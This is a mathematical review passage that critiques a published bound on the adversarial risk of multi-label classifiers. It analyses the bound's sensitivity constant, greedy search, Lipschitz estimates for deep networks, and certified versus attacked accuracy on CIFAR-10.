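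These numbers make it possible to examine Lemma 1 of Yang and colleagues. The lemma holds that the average of $C$ is largest if, for every pair of labels, the cosine of the angle between the signed weight vectors averages 1. The paper gives no proof, but a short one exists if the lengths of the weight vectors are fixed. No sum of vectors is longer than the total of their lengths, and it reaches that total when all the vectors point the same way. (Without fixed lengths there is no maximum at all, since doubling the weights doubles $C$.)

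The average signed cosine is the average of $y_jy_k$ times the cosine between $w_j$ and $w_k$. This average is 1 only if the two labels always agree and their weight vectors are parallel, or the labels always disagree and the vectors point in opposite directions. The lemma's condition therefore limits it to labels that duplicate or exactly negate each other.

The paper nevertheless draws wider conclusions from it. It treats an average signed cosine of 0 as a sign that the weight vectors are orthogonal. But the average is also 0 whenever balanced labels are uncorrelated, however well the weight vectors align. The three classifiers above, with angles of 0°, 60° and 90°, all have an average signed cosine of 0, but their average values of $C$ are 1.5, 1.366 and 1.414.

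The paper also concludes that adversarial risk rises with the average cosine, but even the constant $C$ in its bound doesn't always rise with it. For example, if two balanced labels agree on 55% of examples and their weight vectors are 60° apart, the average signed cosine is 0.05 and the average $C$ is 1.403. If the weight vectors are orthogonal instead, the average signed cosine falls to 0, but the average $C$ rises to 1.414.

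The broad idea still holds in the case that matters most in practice. A classifier with aligned weights gives both labels nearly the same score. If the labels are uncorrelated, it would get one of them wrong about half the time, so training on a large sample is unlikely to produce such a classifier. Weights usually align because the labels are correlated, and if the labels agree on 90% of examples, aligned unit vectors have an average $C$ of 1.9, well above the 1.414 for orthogonal ones.

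### Whether orthogonal labels share an attack

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect of alignment with a drawing of two decision boundaries. A small shift of the input flips both labels when the boundaries nearly coincide, but a shift of the same size flips only one when they cross at right angles. They conclude that the attack cannot transfer between orthogonal labels.

A perturbation along $-v_1$ targets one label and leaves the score of an orthogonal label unchanged. An attacker who wants to harm both can push along $-(v_1+v_2)$, which lowers each margin by 0.71 of the budget, for a total reduction 1.41 times that of an attack on one label. With sixteen orthogonal labels of unit length, a joint attack lowers every margin by a quarter of the budget, for a total reduction of four budgets. If the labels were identical, the total would be sixteen budgets.

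The conclusion holds up better for flipped predictions than for hinge loss. If every label is the same distance from its boundary, flipping sixteen orthogonal labels takes a perturbation four times as large as flipping one, whereas sixteen identical labels flip together. Hinge loss, however, can increase a lot through many small reductions in margin, even if no prediction changes.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, found the same square-root law for networks that perform several tasks. They analysed small L2 attacks on the average loss over $M$ tasks, assuming that the tasks' loss gradients have mean zero and the same typical size. For uncorrelated gradients, the damage to the average loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt M$. They present this as a gain in robustness, which is correct for an average, but the multi-label hinge loss is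 a sum, so the damage to it is $M$ times larger and grows as $\sqrt M$. If every pair of gradients has correlation $\rho$, their formula for the average becomes $\sqrt{(1+(M-1)\rho)/M}$. $C/m$ has exactly this form for unit signed vectors whose pairwise cosines all equal some $\rho\ge0$. Even weak alignment therefore matters when there are many labels. For sixteen labels, $C$ is 4 at $\rho=0$, 6.3 at $\rho=0.1$ and 11.7 at $\rho=0.5$.

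Mao and colleagues checked this on a trained network that labels every pixel of a street scene, treating each pixel as a task. As predicted, the gradient of the average loss became smaller when they included more randomly chosen pixels in the attacked loss.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) repeated the work more broadly in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, with 935 combinations of eleven vision tasks. They confirmed the earlier conclusion for L2 attacks, but adding tasks did not reliably make a network more robust under L∞ attacks or with budgets above 4/255. They argue that the vulnerability of each added task matters more than the number of tasks. This fits the formula for $C$, where one very long weight vector can outweigh all the others.

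The choice of norm may also explain part of the difference, because under an L∞ attack, whether two labels' weight vectors are orthogonal does not determine how much one perturbation can harm both labels. The dual norm for this attack is L1. Suppose one label uses only the first input, with weights $(1,0)$, and another uses only the second, with weights $(0,1)$. An L∞ attacker can move both inputs by the full budget, so both labels reach their worst case at once and $C=2$, the sum of the two norms. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are also orthogonal, but their L1 norms are 2 each and the norm of their sum is also 2, so attacking both labels adds no more loss than attacking one.

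### Simple limits on the constant

For an L2 attack, some easily computed quantities enclose $C$:

$$\max_j\|w_j\|\;\le\;C\;\le\;\min\Big\{\sum_j\|w_j\|,\;\sqrt m\,\sigma(W)\Big\}.$$

The lower limit holds because the attacker can concentrate on the most sensitive label. The sum of lengths comes from the triangle inequality. In the last expression, $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. The numbers $b_jy_j$ form a vector of length at most $\sqrt m$, and the transposed matrix stretches it by a factor of at most $\sigma(W)$. The 2020 theorem of Yang and colleagues uses the spectral norm without the factor $\sqrt m$ because its loss is the Euclidean length of the vector of label errors, while the loss here is the sum of the hinge losses.

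Which upper limit is tighter depends on the vectors. Sixteen orthogonal vectors of length 1 have lengths that sum to 16, while the spectral limit $\sqrt m\,\sigma(W)$ is 4, the exact value of $C$. With one vector of length 10 and fifteen of length 0.1, still orthogonal, the lengths sum to 11.5 and the spectral limit is 40, while $C$ is barely above 10. Neither limit depends on the signs of the labels, so for two opposed signed vectors of length 1, both limits equal 2, although $C=1$.

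Using the sum of lengths amounts to letting the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each label. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) addresses the same kind of slack for adversarial patches, where an attacker may change one small region of an image arbitrarily. Its basic method guarantees each label's prediction separately. A second procedure proves stronger guarantees when the attacker has only one patch, because a single patch cannot change the predictions for two labels that are vulnerable only in different places.

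Conflict between labels cannot reduce $C$ below a limit set by the lengths of the weight vectors. Averaged over all subsets of labels, the squared length of the signed sum is at least a quarter of the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. At least one subset must reach this average, so $C$ is at least 2 for sixteen vectors of length 1, whatever their directions.

The alignment between the weight vectors also puts an upper limit on $C$. For an ordinarily trained linear classifier on the phone-app data, Yang and colleagues report an average absolute cosine of 0.23 between the sixteen weight vectors, including each vector's cosine of 1 with itself. If all the vectors had length 1, the squared length of any signed sum of them would be at most $0.23\times16^2\approx59$. $C$ would then be at most 7.7, less than half of the 16 that identical labels would give.

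### Why the exact value is hard to compute

Computing $C$ from its definition means finding the best of $2^m$ subsets. With sixteen labels there are 65,536 subsets, and since $C$ depends only on an example's labels, a computer can easily check them all for each of the 966 apps in the dataset. With 80 labels there are about $10^{24}$. A training method that penalises $C$ would also have to repeat the search whenever the weights change.

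This task is the longest vector sum problem: given a set of vectors, find the subset whose sum is longest. Shenmaier (2017), in *The Longest Vector Sum Problem*, notes that it is strongly NP-hard for Euclidean length, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP.

There is an exception when the vectors lie in a space of few dimensions. If $s$ is the longest sum, the best subset must contain every vector that has a positive inner product with $s$, because adding a missing one would lengthen the sum. It cannot contain any vector with a negative inner product, because removing it would also lengthen the sum. Some hyperplane through the origin therefore separates the chosen vectors from the rest, and in low dimensions there are few ways to make such a split. *An exact algorithm for finding a vector subset with the longest sum* (Shenmaier, 2017) gives an algorithm that takes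 time proportional to $n^{d-1}(d+\log n)$ for $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions. In two dimensions, this is almost linear in $n$.

Inputs usually have far too many dimensions for this method, but only the space spanned by the weight vectors matters. If the weight vectors for forty labels are all linear combinations of the same two vectors, the problem is two-dimensional, even for images with thousands of pixels.

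The general case requires an approximation. Shenmaier (2018), in *Approximability of the Problem of Finding a Vector Subset*, proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a subset whose sum is at least $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times as long as the longest possible, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. Dividing the length of that sum by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ gives an upper bound on $C$ that is at most about 25% too high.

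For an L∞ attack, it helps to consider the related problem of choosing a plus or minus sign for each of several vectors so that their sum has the largest possible norm. $C$ is exactly half this largest norm when the vectors are the signed weight vectors and their total. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan, 2010) describes a method by Nesterov that approximates the largest norm to within a factor of 2.3, for both the Euclidean norm and the L1 norm that an L∞ attack requires. An L1 attack is much easier to handle because its dual norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. It is enough to add up the positive and negative entries of the signed vectors separately in each coordinate and take the largest total in absolute value.

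### The greedy search and where it fails

Yang and colleagues use a greedy search, their Algorithm 1. They wrote it for a variant of $C$ that divides each label's gradient by its score, and they adapt that variant into a training penalty. The search works the same way on any set of vectors. It starts with no labels. In each round, it tries adding each remaining label and finds the one that makes the sum longest. If the new sum is shorter than the previous one, the search stops. Otherwise it keeps the label and continues. For sixteen labels this takes at most 136 trials.

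They justify the search by asserting that the objective is submodular, citing *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016). That paper describes submodularity as diminishing returns, meaning that adding an item to a set never gains more after the set has grown. It also restates the classical guarantee that, if a submodular function never decreases as the set grows, greedy search finds at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best value for a set of the same size.

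An example with three labels, whose one-dimensional signed weights are 1.1, −1 and −1, shows that $C$ lacks both properties. The search picks 1.1, the longest, and stops there because adding either of the others would shorten the sum to 0.1. The best subset is the two negative weights, whose sum has length 2. Returns increase in this example, since adding one −1 to $\{1.1\}$ changes the length by −1 and then adding the other changes it by +0.8.

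The greedy value is the length of one subset's sum, so it can never exceed $C$, but a valid perturbation term needs a number that is at least $C$. Suppose the input is 1, the margins are 1.1, −1 and −1, and the budget is 0.1. Moving the input to 1.1 adds 0.1 to the loss of each of the last two labels and nothing to the first. The attack adds 0.2 in total, which is more than the budget times the greedy value, 0.11. With one weight of 1.1 and fifteen of −1, the greedy value is still 1.1, but $C$ is 15.

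Greedy search can also fail when all three labels are correct before the attack, unlike in this example, where two are misclassified. With the signed vectors $(1.1,0.1)$, $(-1,0.1)$ and $(-1,0.1)$ and the input $(0,10)$, all three labels are correct with a margin of 1. Greedy search again stops after the first vector, at a length of 1.10, while the other two sum to a vector of length 2.01.

The theorem of Elenberg and colleagues doesn't cover this objective. It concerns problems such as choosing a few variables for a regression, where all the coefficients are refitted whenever a variable is added. A useless variable can receive a coefficient of zero, so the fit never gets worse. In $C$, every chosen vector enters at full length, and a bad choice shortens the sum. Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only weak submodularity, a looser property with weaker guarantees. Yang and colleagues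 (2020) cite the same theorem for a greedy search over the labels an attacker can flip, and claim that the search achieves at least a quarter of the best value of their objective, but that guarantee requires full submodularity.

Greedy search finds the best subset of labels when no two signed weight vectors form an obtuse angle. Each added vector then lengthens the sum, so the search ends with all the labels. It may miss the best subset when labels conflict, meaning that a perturbation that harms some of them helps others.

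An underestimate may still rank classifiers correctly. On each of three datasets, Yang and colleagues trained classifiers at five strengths of regularisation and compared the greedy score with an estimate of how many labels an attack could flip. Both measures ranked the classifiers in the same order on all three datasets. On the phone-app data, for example, the score fell from 31.5 to 11.2 as the estimated number of flipped labels fell from 13.5 to 4.3. This is modest support, because stronger regularisation shrinks the weights and would tend to lower both numbers. The estimate of flipped labels also came from a greedy search.

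## Estimating the added loss in deep networks

Yang and colleagues asserted that the theorem extends to networks but did not prove it. They ran experiments on Inception-V3, a deep image network, but never computed the bound for it. In a network, the scores are $W\,\mathrm{Rep}(x)$ instead of $Wx$, where $W$ is the last layer and the representation $\mathrm{Rep}(x)$ is the list of numbers that the earlier layers compute.

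The bound is false for networks if $C$ is computed from the last layer alone. For example, a linear score $w\cdot x$ is also the output of a network that multiplies the input by 10 and then applies the weights $w/10$. The classifier and the loss an attack can add are unchanged, but $C$ is ten times smaller. Larger multipliers would make the perturbation term arbitrarily small.

The extension needs a limit on how far the representation can move under attack. Let

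$$\rho(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\mathrm{Rep}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{Rep}(x)\|_2 .$$

An attack on the input shifts the representation that reaches the last layer by at most $\rho(x)$. The argument for several labels then applies with $\rho(x)$ as the budget, so $\Delta_\varepsilon(W,z)\le\rho(x)\,C$, with $C$ measured in L2. In the linear case with an L2 attack, $\rho(x)=\varepsilon$. In a network, finding $\rho(x)$ requires searching for a worst-case perturbation, so in practice one has to bound $\rho(x)$, or directly bound the change in the scores or the loss.

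### Multiplying the layers' constants

A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance its input moves. With L2 distances, the smallest such constant is the spectral norm for a weight matrix and 1 for ReLU, the function $\max\{0,x\}$ that many networks apply between their matrices. When one function feeds into another, their constants multiply, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid constant for the whole chain. If $L$ is such a constant for the representation, an L2 attack adds at most $\varepsilon LC$ to the loss.

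This is cheap to compute and covers every input, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial review, call the product "overly pessimistic". A very small network shows how bad it can be:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

In a network whose first layer copies the input to two neurons with the weights $(1,1)$ and whose last layer combines them with the weights $(1,-1)$, the output is always 0, so the true sensitivity is 0. Each layer has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. This product would equal the true sensitivity if the first layer's output pointed in the direction that the last layer stretches most. Here the first layer produces only multiples of $(1,1)$, which the last layer maps to zero.

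The error in the product of the layers' constants compounds with depth. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe SeqLip, a method that corrects the product for misalignment between neighbouring layers. If the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers were random and independent, the correction would divide the product by about $\pi$ at each junction, or by almost 30,000 over the nine junctions of a ten-layer network. In trained networks these directions are not independent, so the real correction differs. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, raise the block's constant to 1 plus the constant of the part they skip. Twenty such blocks in a row, each skipping a part with constant 1, give a bound of $2^{20}$, about a million.

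Tighter upper bounds require more computation. LipSDP computes one by solving a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices. On the cancelling network, both LipSDP and SeqLip give 1, which is half the product but still not 0. Both methods let the slope of each ReLU be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and slopes of 1 and 0 do not cancel. LipMIP uses integer programming, and Luo and colleagues describe it as exact for ReLU networks on bounded sets of inputs, though it needs much more computation. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in general, and under a common assumption about the difficulty of such problems, efficient algorithms cannot approximate it well.

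The alternative is to build a network whose constant is known in advance, for instance by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal so that no layer stretches distances. The representation then moves by at most $\varepsilon$ under an L2 attack, and the linear perturbation term applies unchanged. Yang and colleagues' claim about the perturbation term is therefore correct for these networks.

For such networks, it also takes little computation to certify a prediction, that is, to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes it. Suppose the scores of a multiclass classifier have joint L2 constant $L$. The gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most $\sqrt2L$ per unit of L2 distance, so the prediction cannot change within a distance equal to the gap divided by $\sqrt2L$. Brau and colleagues point out that this distance may still be close to zero if training has not produced large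 gaps.

The global constant is infinite for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows. The constant is finite within a ball of inputs, but one bound that Luo and colleagues review grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens and, for large balls, with the square of the radius. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

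### Slopes near one input

The perturbation term averages over training examples, so bounding it requires only the sensitivity of the loss near each example. Let $L_\varepsilon(x)$ be the steepest slope of the loss, measured in the dual norm, at any point the attacker can reach from $x$. The loss never rises faster than this on the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, so the attack adds at most $\varepsilon L_\varepsilon(x)$. The cancelling network has slope 0 everywhere, so this local Lipschitz bound is exact for it.

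For several labels, the same argument works with the gradients of the label scores $h_j$:

$$\Delta_\varepsilon\le\varepsilon\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{b\in\{0,1\}^m}\Big\|\sum_j b_j\,y_j\nabla h_j(x')\Big\|_* .$$

This is the joint sensitivity constant with gradients in place of weight vectors. It accounts for cancellation inside the network as well as between labels, whereas $\rho(x)\,C$ does not depend on whether the representation moves in a direction that affects the last layer's output.

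An obvious shortcut is to use only the gradient at $x$, which one backward pass through the network provides. The variant of $C$ in Yang and colleagues' greedy search does this. For a smooth loss, the budget times the gradient's dual norm approaches the true added loss as the budget shrinks. At any fixed budget it can be far too low or far too high. Consider a network whose output serves as the loss:

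$$g(x)=100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05)-100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.06).$$

The loss is 0 up to $x=0.05$, rises linearly to 1 at $x=0.06$ and stays there. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker starting from $x=0$ can add a loss of 1, but the estimate, which is the slope times the budget, is zero because the slope at 0 is zero. At $x=0.055$ the slope is 100, so the estimate is 10, although the loss can only rise from 0.5 to 1.

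The gradient estimate can be too low even for a linear classifier, because the hinge loss has zero gradient at every margin above 1. In the linear example with a margin of 1.2 and a reach of 0.5, the estimate is 0, but the attack raises the loss by 0.3.

A curvature term can turn the gradient estimate into a valid bound. If the gradient changes by at most $H$ times the distance moved, everywhere within an L2 budget, then

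$$\Delta_\varepsilon\le\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2+\tfrac12H\varepsilon^2 .$$

For the loss $50x^2$ at $x=0$, the gradient is 0 and $H=100$. With a budget of 0.1, the bound is 0.5, which is exact, while the local Lipschitz bound is 1. But in a ReLU network the slope jumps at each corner, so generally no finite $H$ exists. Rounding the ramp's corners over a width of 0.001 would make $H$ about 100,000 and the correction about 500, even though the loss never exceeds 1. Measuring the curvature only at $x$ would not help, because the ramp is flat around 0.

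Finding the steepest slope within the budget is again hard. Fast-Lip, another method that Luo and colleagues review, bounds it by identifying which ReLUs stay on or off throughout the region and allowing the rest to be in either state. On the cancelling network with a budget of 0.1, the bound is 0 at $x=1$, where both ReLUs are always on, but 1 at $x=0.05$, where the region includes the corner.

CLEVER instead samples gradients at random points in the region and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate to the largest one. Luo and colleagues judge it scalable and often tight, but it gives no guarantee. The steep part of the ramp covers only 5% of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, so all twenty random samples miss it 36% of the time. Every sampled gradient is then zero, which gives the extrapolation no information about the steep part.

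### Attacks below, certificates above

While an attack gives only a lower bound on the added loss, a verifier computes an upper limit on the loss over all allowed perturbations. With $L$ now denoting a global constant for the loss,

$$\text{attack}\le\Delta_\varepsilon\le\text{certified bound},\qquad \Delta_\varepsilon\le\varepsilon L_\varepsilon(x)\le\varepsilon L .$$

The simplest verifier uses interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each input number can take and computes the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. The table compares this verifier with the other estimates on the two small networks, with a budget of 0.1. The attack starts at the clean input and follows the gradient to increase the loss.

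| Network and input | Gradient estimate | Attack | True added loss | Interval bound | Local Lipschitz charge | Spectral product charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling network, $x=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Ramp, $x=0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Ramp, $x=0.055$ | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The gradient estimate can't be ranked by size against the others, because it is below the true value at one point of the ramp and above it at another. The interval bound and the local Lipschitz bound are both valid, but neither is always smaller. On the cancelling network, interval propagation does not account for the two neurons always having the same value, so it allows one to be 1.1 while the other is 0.9.

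At $x=0$ on the ramp, the gradient is zero, so the attack finds no added loss. Adding its result to the clean loss would give a bound of 0, but the adversarial loss is 1. Random starting points within the budget would help here, since a quarter of them lie on or beyond the slope, but the result would still not be a guaranteed bound.

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true adversarial risk and the risk that an attack finds "obscurity". To measure it, they used an attack that compares the loss at pairs of nearby points and needs no gradients. One defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation under an L∞ budget of 8/255. The new attack cut this to below 10%, so the original evaluation had missed at least 65 percentage points of adversarial error. A network trained on attacked images stayed at about 47% accuracy. The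 older attacks may have closely estimated the true adversarial risk for that kind of network, but the experiment cannot prove that they did.

Complete verifiers can settle the question for a given image, but their running time can grow exponentially because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Practical verifiers compute approximate bounds first and, where these are too loose, split the problem into cases. For the multi-label hinge loss, one could certify each label's lowest margin separately and add up the losses. The sum is a valid upper bound, but it brings back the slack that the joint constant removes.

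### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2026

Measuring attacked and certified accuracy on the same network shows how closely current methods can bound the added loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both for seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks. They trained one network on attacked images, then used it as the teacher for a second network, whose training also minimised the interval bound. Attacked accuracy is the share of held-out images that the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation can cause an error. The last column is calculated by subtraction from the clean accuracy.

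| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Added error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | 16.3 to 88.7 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 10.8 to 14.1 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | 31.6 to 73.6 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 17.0 to 17.9 |

At 8/255, the student's added error is known to within one percentage point, while the teacher's certified bound on the adversarial error rate is a vacuous 100%. The teacher is still probably more robust, because it is more accurate under attack and the student's true adversarial accuracy cannot exceed 36.69%.

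There is little evidence for the teacher's certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it failed on each of the first ten. Even if it could certify 26% of all images, it would fail on ten in a row about one time in twenty. But the difference between the teacher and the student is much too large for the small sample to explain.

The gap between attacked and certified accuracy depends on how the network was trained as well as on the verifier. Interval bounds are loose on most networks, but training against them produces networks on which verification works well. Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse results, and cite earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth training objective. How a student network learns from its teacher also affects the gap. In a controlled comparison at a perturbation size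 of 2/255, the gap was 3.2 percentage points for Melis and colleagues' method and 10.2 for a rival method that made the student imitate the teacher's internal representation.

The highest certified accuracy they list at 8/255 is 40.39%, for SortNet, a network designed to have Lipschitz constant 1. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack at the same budget for ResNet18, a common image network. Because the architectures differ, part of this ten-point gap may be real robustness that certifiable networks give up, so the gap does not measure how loose any verifier is.

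Much of the work on Lipschitz-bounded networks reports L2 certificates, which need to be compared separately from L∞ results. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with 136 million weights, and 49.0% certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 108/255, or 0.42. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with L2 length up to 1.74, so the certified accuracy is only weak evidence of performance on the L∞ benchmark. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) compares L2 certificates with L∞ attacks and finds that accuracy under attack is markedly higher than certified accuracy even at small budgets. The gap widens at large budgets, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between the norms.

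These accuracies all come from held-out images, but the perturbation term is calculated from the added loss on the training sample. Verifying CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images one after another, at 1,000 seconds each, would take about 19 months for a single set of learned weights.

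## Averaging over learned weights or taking the worst of them

The limits on added loss described so far hold for one set of weights at a time. Yang and colleagues bound a risk averaged over training runs, so their perturbation term has to cover all the weights that training may produce. They use the largest added loss over these weights, but the average is enough.

### The supremum in the theorem

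For the training data, the theorem (their equation 4) gives

$$\mathbb E\,\hat R_\varepsilon(W)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\hat R(W)+\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon\,C_{w,Z_i}\Big].$$

Here $C_{w,z}$ is the joint sensitivity constant for weights $w$ and example $z$, and $\mathcal W_A$ is the set of reachable weights, which the learning algorithm $A$ could output. The supremum (sup) is the largest value over that set or, if none exists, the smallest number that no value exceeds.

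The paper's supplement proves the other parts of the theorem but not this one. It does contain the inequality that a proof needs, $\ell_\varepsilon(w,z)\le\ell(w,z)+\varepsilon\,C_{w,z}$, which holds for all weights and examples. Insert the learned weights $W$, average over the training examples, then average over samples and the algorithm's randomness:

$$\mathbb E\,\hat R_\varepsilon(W)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\hat R(W)+\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon\,C_{W,Z_i}\Big].$$

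This bound has no supremum. The weights from any run are among the reachable ones, so replacing them with the worst reachable weights cannot make the last term smaller. Equation 4 is therefore true but needlessly loose. With the supremum, nothing inside the brackets depends on the algorithm's random choices, so averaging over them has no effect.

The supremum probably comes from the other half of the theorem, the step to new data. That step does need a supremum, because its proof separates the weights from the sample that produced them.

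### Which weights are reachable

Yang and colleagues define the reachable weights as all those that the algorithm may learn from a data set drawn from the distribution. This could mean the weights it may learn from the sample at hand, with only the algorithm's randomness varying (the narrow reading), or those it may learn from any sample (the wide reading).

The readings differ most for a deterministic algorithm. Each sample leads to exactly one set of weights, so on the narrow reading the supremum is taken over a single set of weights and the two bounds coincide. On the wide reading, the supremum covers the weights learned from every possible sample, however unlikely. A linear support vector machine, the type of classifier in the phone-app experiments, is deterministic in this sense if its objective includes the usual penalty on large weights, because that objective has a single minimum.

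The wide reading fits the whole theorem better, because the generalisation term uses the same set $\mathcal W_A$ for a new example, with no particular training sample to refer to.

In *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) study algorithms that use the sample to select a set of classifiers and then pick one classifier from that set. They warn that the union of the sets from all possible samples can be so rich that bounds based on it are uninformative. Their bounds are tighter when the sets are stable, meaning that when one training example changes, every classifier in the old set has a counterpart in the new set with nearly the same losses.

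*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shrinks the merged set by keeping only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from a chosen collection of samples. If the collection leaves out only very unlikely samples, the guarantee still holds with high probability. However, a bound on the average risk must add back the contribution of the omitted samples.

A supremum also raises technical problems that an average avoids. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) has to assume that a supremum over a data-dependent set is measurable (regular enough to have an expectation). If an algorithm outputs very large weights for a single sample of probability zero, the wide supremum rises but the average doesn't change.

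### Rare runs and unlimited noise

Suppose a single-label linear classifier has sensitivity 1 after 99% of training runs and 100 after the other 1%. The mean sensitivity is $0.99\times1+0.01\times100=1.99$, while the supremum is 100. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, using the mean adds about 0.02 to the clean training risk. Using the supremum adds 1, which makes the bound on the error rate vacuous. If only one run in a million had sensitivity 100, the mean would drop to about 1.0001, but the supremum would still be 100.

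If the bad runs come from unlucky random numbers that can occur with any sample, both readings of "reachable" give 100. If the algorithm is deterministic and one sample in a hundred leads to the bad weights, the narrow supremum is 1 for most samples and 100 for the rest, so its average over samples is again 1.99. The wide supremum is 100 for every sample. Leaving out the bad samples would reduce the wide supremum to 1, but those samples account for about half of the mean.

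The supremum can even be infinite. Some algorithms add Gaussian noise to the learned weights, for example to protect the privacy of the training data, and PAC-Bayes bounds often analyse random weights of this kind. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so weights of any length are reachable from every sample. The average remains finite. Let the weights before noise be a vector $w$ of L2 norm 5 in 10,000 dimensions, and let the noise have standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. Then

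$$\mathbb E\|W\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\|W\|_2^2}\;=\;\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2+10{,}000\times0.1^2}\;=\;\sqrt{25+100}\;\approx\;11.18.$$

The inequality holds because the mean of a quantity never exceeds the square root of its mean square. Single runs stay close to this value, since the probability that the norm exceeds 12.2 is less than $10^{-21}$ by a standard inequality for Gaussian noise.

The noise still makes the classifier easier to attack, and the average correctly includes this effect. For an input of length 1, the noise typically changes the clean score by only about 0.1, because its direction is random. But an attacker who knows the final weights can choose a perturbation that exploits the noise too. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the attack can lower the margin by about 1.12, compared with 0.5 before the noise was added.

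The supremum has a practical advantage because an algorithm's design sometimes bounds it without any knowledge of the data. Suppose training minimises the mean hinge loss plus $\frac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2$. This objective equals 1 when all weights are zero, so its minimum is at most 1, and the learned weights have norm at most $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. For $\lambda=0.01$, this bound is about 14.1 for every possible sample.

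The average usually has to be estimated from training runs, and a few runs can easily miss a rare outcome. In the example where 1% of runs are bad, there is a 37% chance that a hundred independent runs would all have sensitivity 1. The estimate would then be 1, about half the true mean.

### The order of the supremum and the mean

In equation 4, one set of weights has to be the worst for the training sample as a whole. Choosing the worst weights separately for each example gives a larger number. In the simplest case, there are two reachable sets of weights and two training examples, with these sensitivities:

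| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weights B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst weights for each example | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The supremum of the mean is 0.5, while the mean of the supremum is 1. The plain average over training runs is also 0.5, however often training produces A or B. With $n$ examples and $n$ sets of weights, each sensitive at a different example, the two suprema would be $1/n$ and 1. In general,

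$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_i C_{W,Z_i}\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w}\frac1n\sum_i C_{w,Z_i}\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\sup_{w}C_{w,Z_i}\Big].$$

The theorem's generalisation term uses the looser order, with the worst weights chosen anew for each example.

Only a nonlinear classifier can have a sensitivity of 0 at one example and 1 at another, such as a network whose output is flat around one input and steep around the other. For a linear classifier with a single label, the sensitivity at every example is the norm of the weights, so the order makes no difference.

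With several labels, it matters whether we take the supremum over learned weights before or after averaging over examples. Suppose two labels each have a weight vector of length 1, and the two vectors are aligned after one training run and opposed after another. The labels are equal in the first example and different in the second. The sensitivities of the two examples are 2 and 1 with the aligned weights, and 1 and 2 with the opposed weights. The supremum of the mean is therefore 1.5, while the mean of the supremum is 2.

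For linear classifiers and L2 attacks, the number of labels limits this difference. Let $S$ be the square root of the sum of the weight vectors' squared lengths. With $m$ labels, $C$ is between $S/2$ and $\sqrt m\,S$. For fixed weights, $C$ can therefore vary between examples by a factor of at most $2\sqrt m$, which is 8 for sixteen labels. The ratio between the two suprema has the same limit.

### What an average guarantees for one run

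Anyone who deploys a classifier has one training sample and one set of weights. Bounding adversarial risk on the training data requires no averaging, because the inequality behind equation 4 holds in every run. The adversarial training risk of the learned weights is at most their clean training risk plus the budget times their mean sensitivity.

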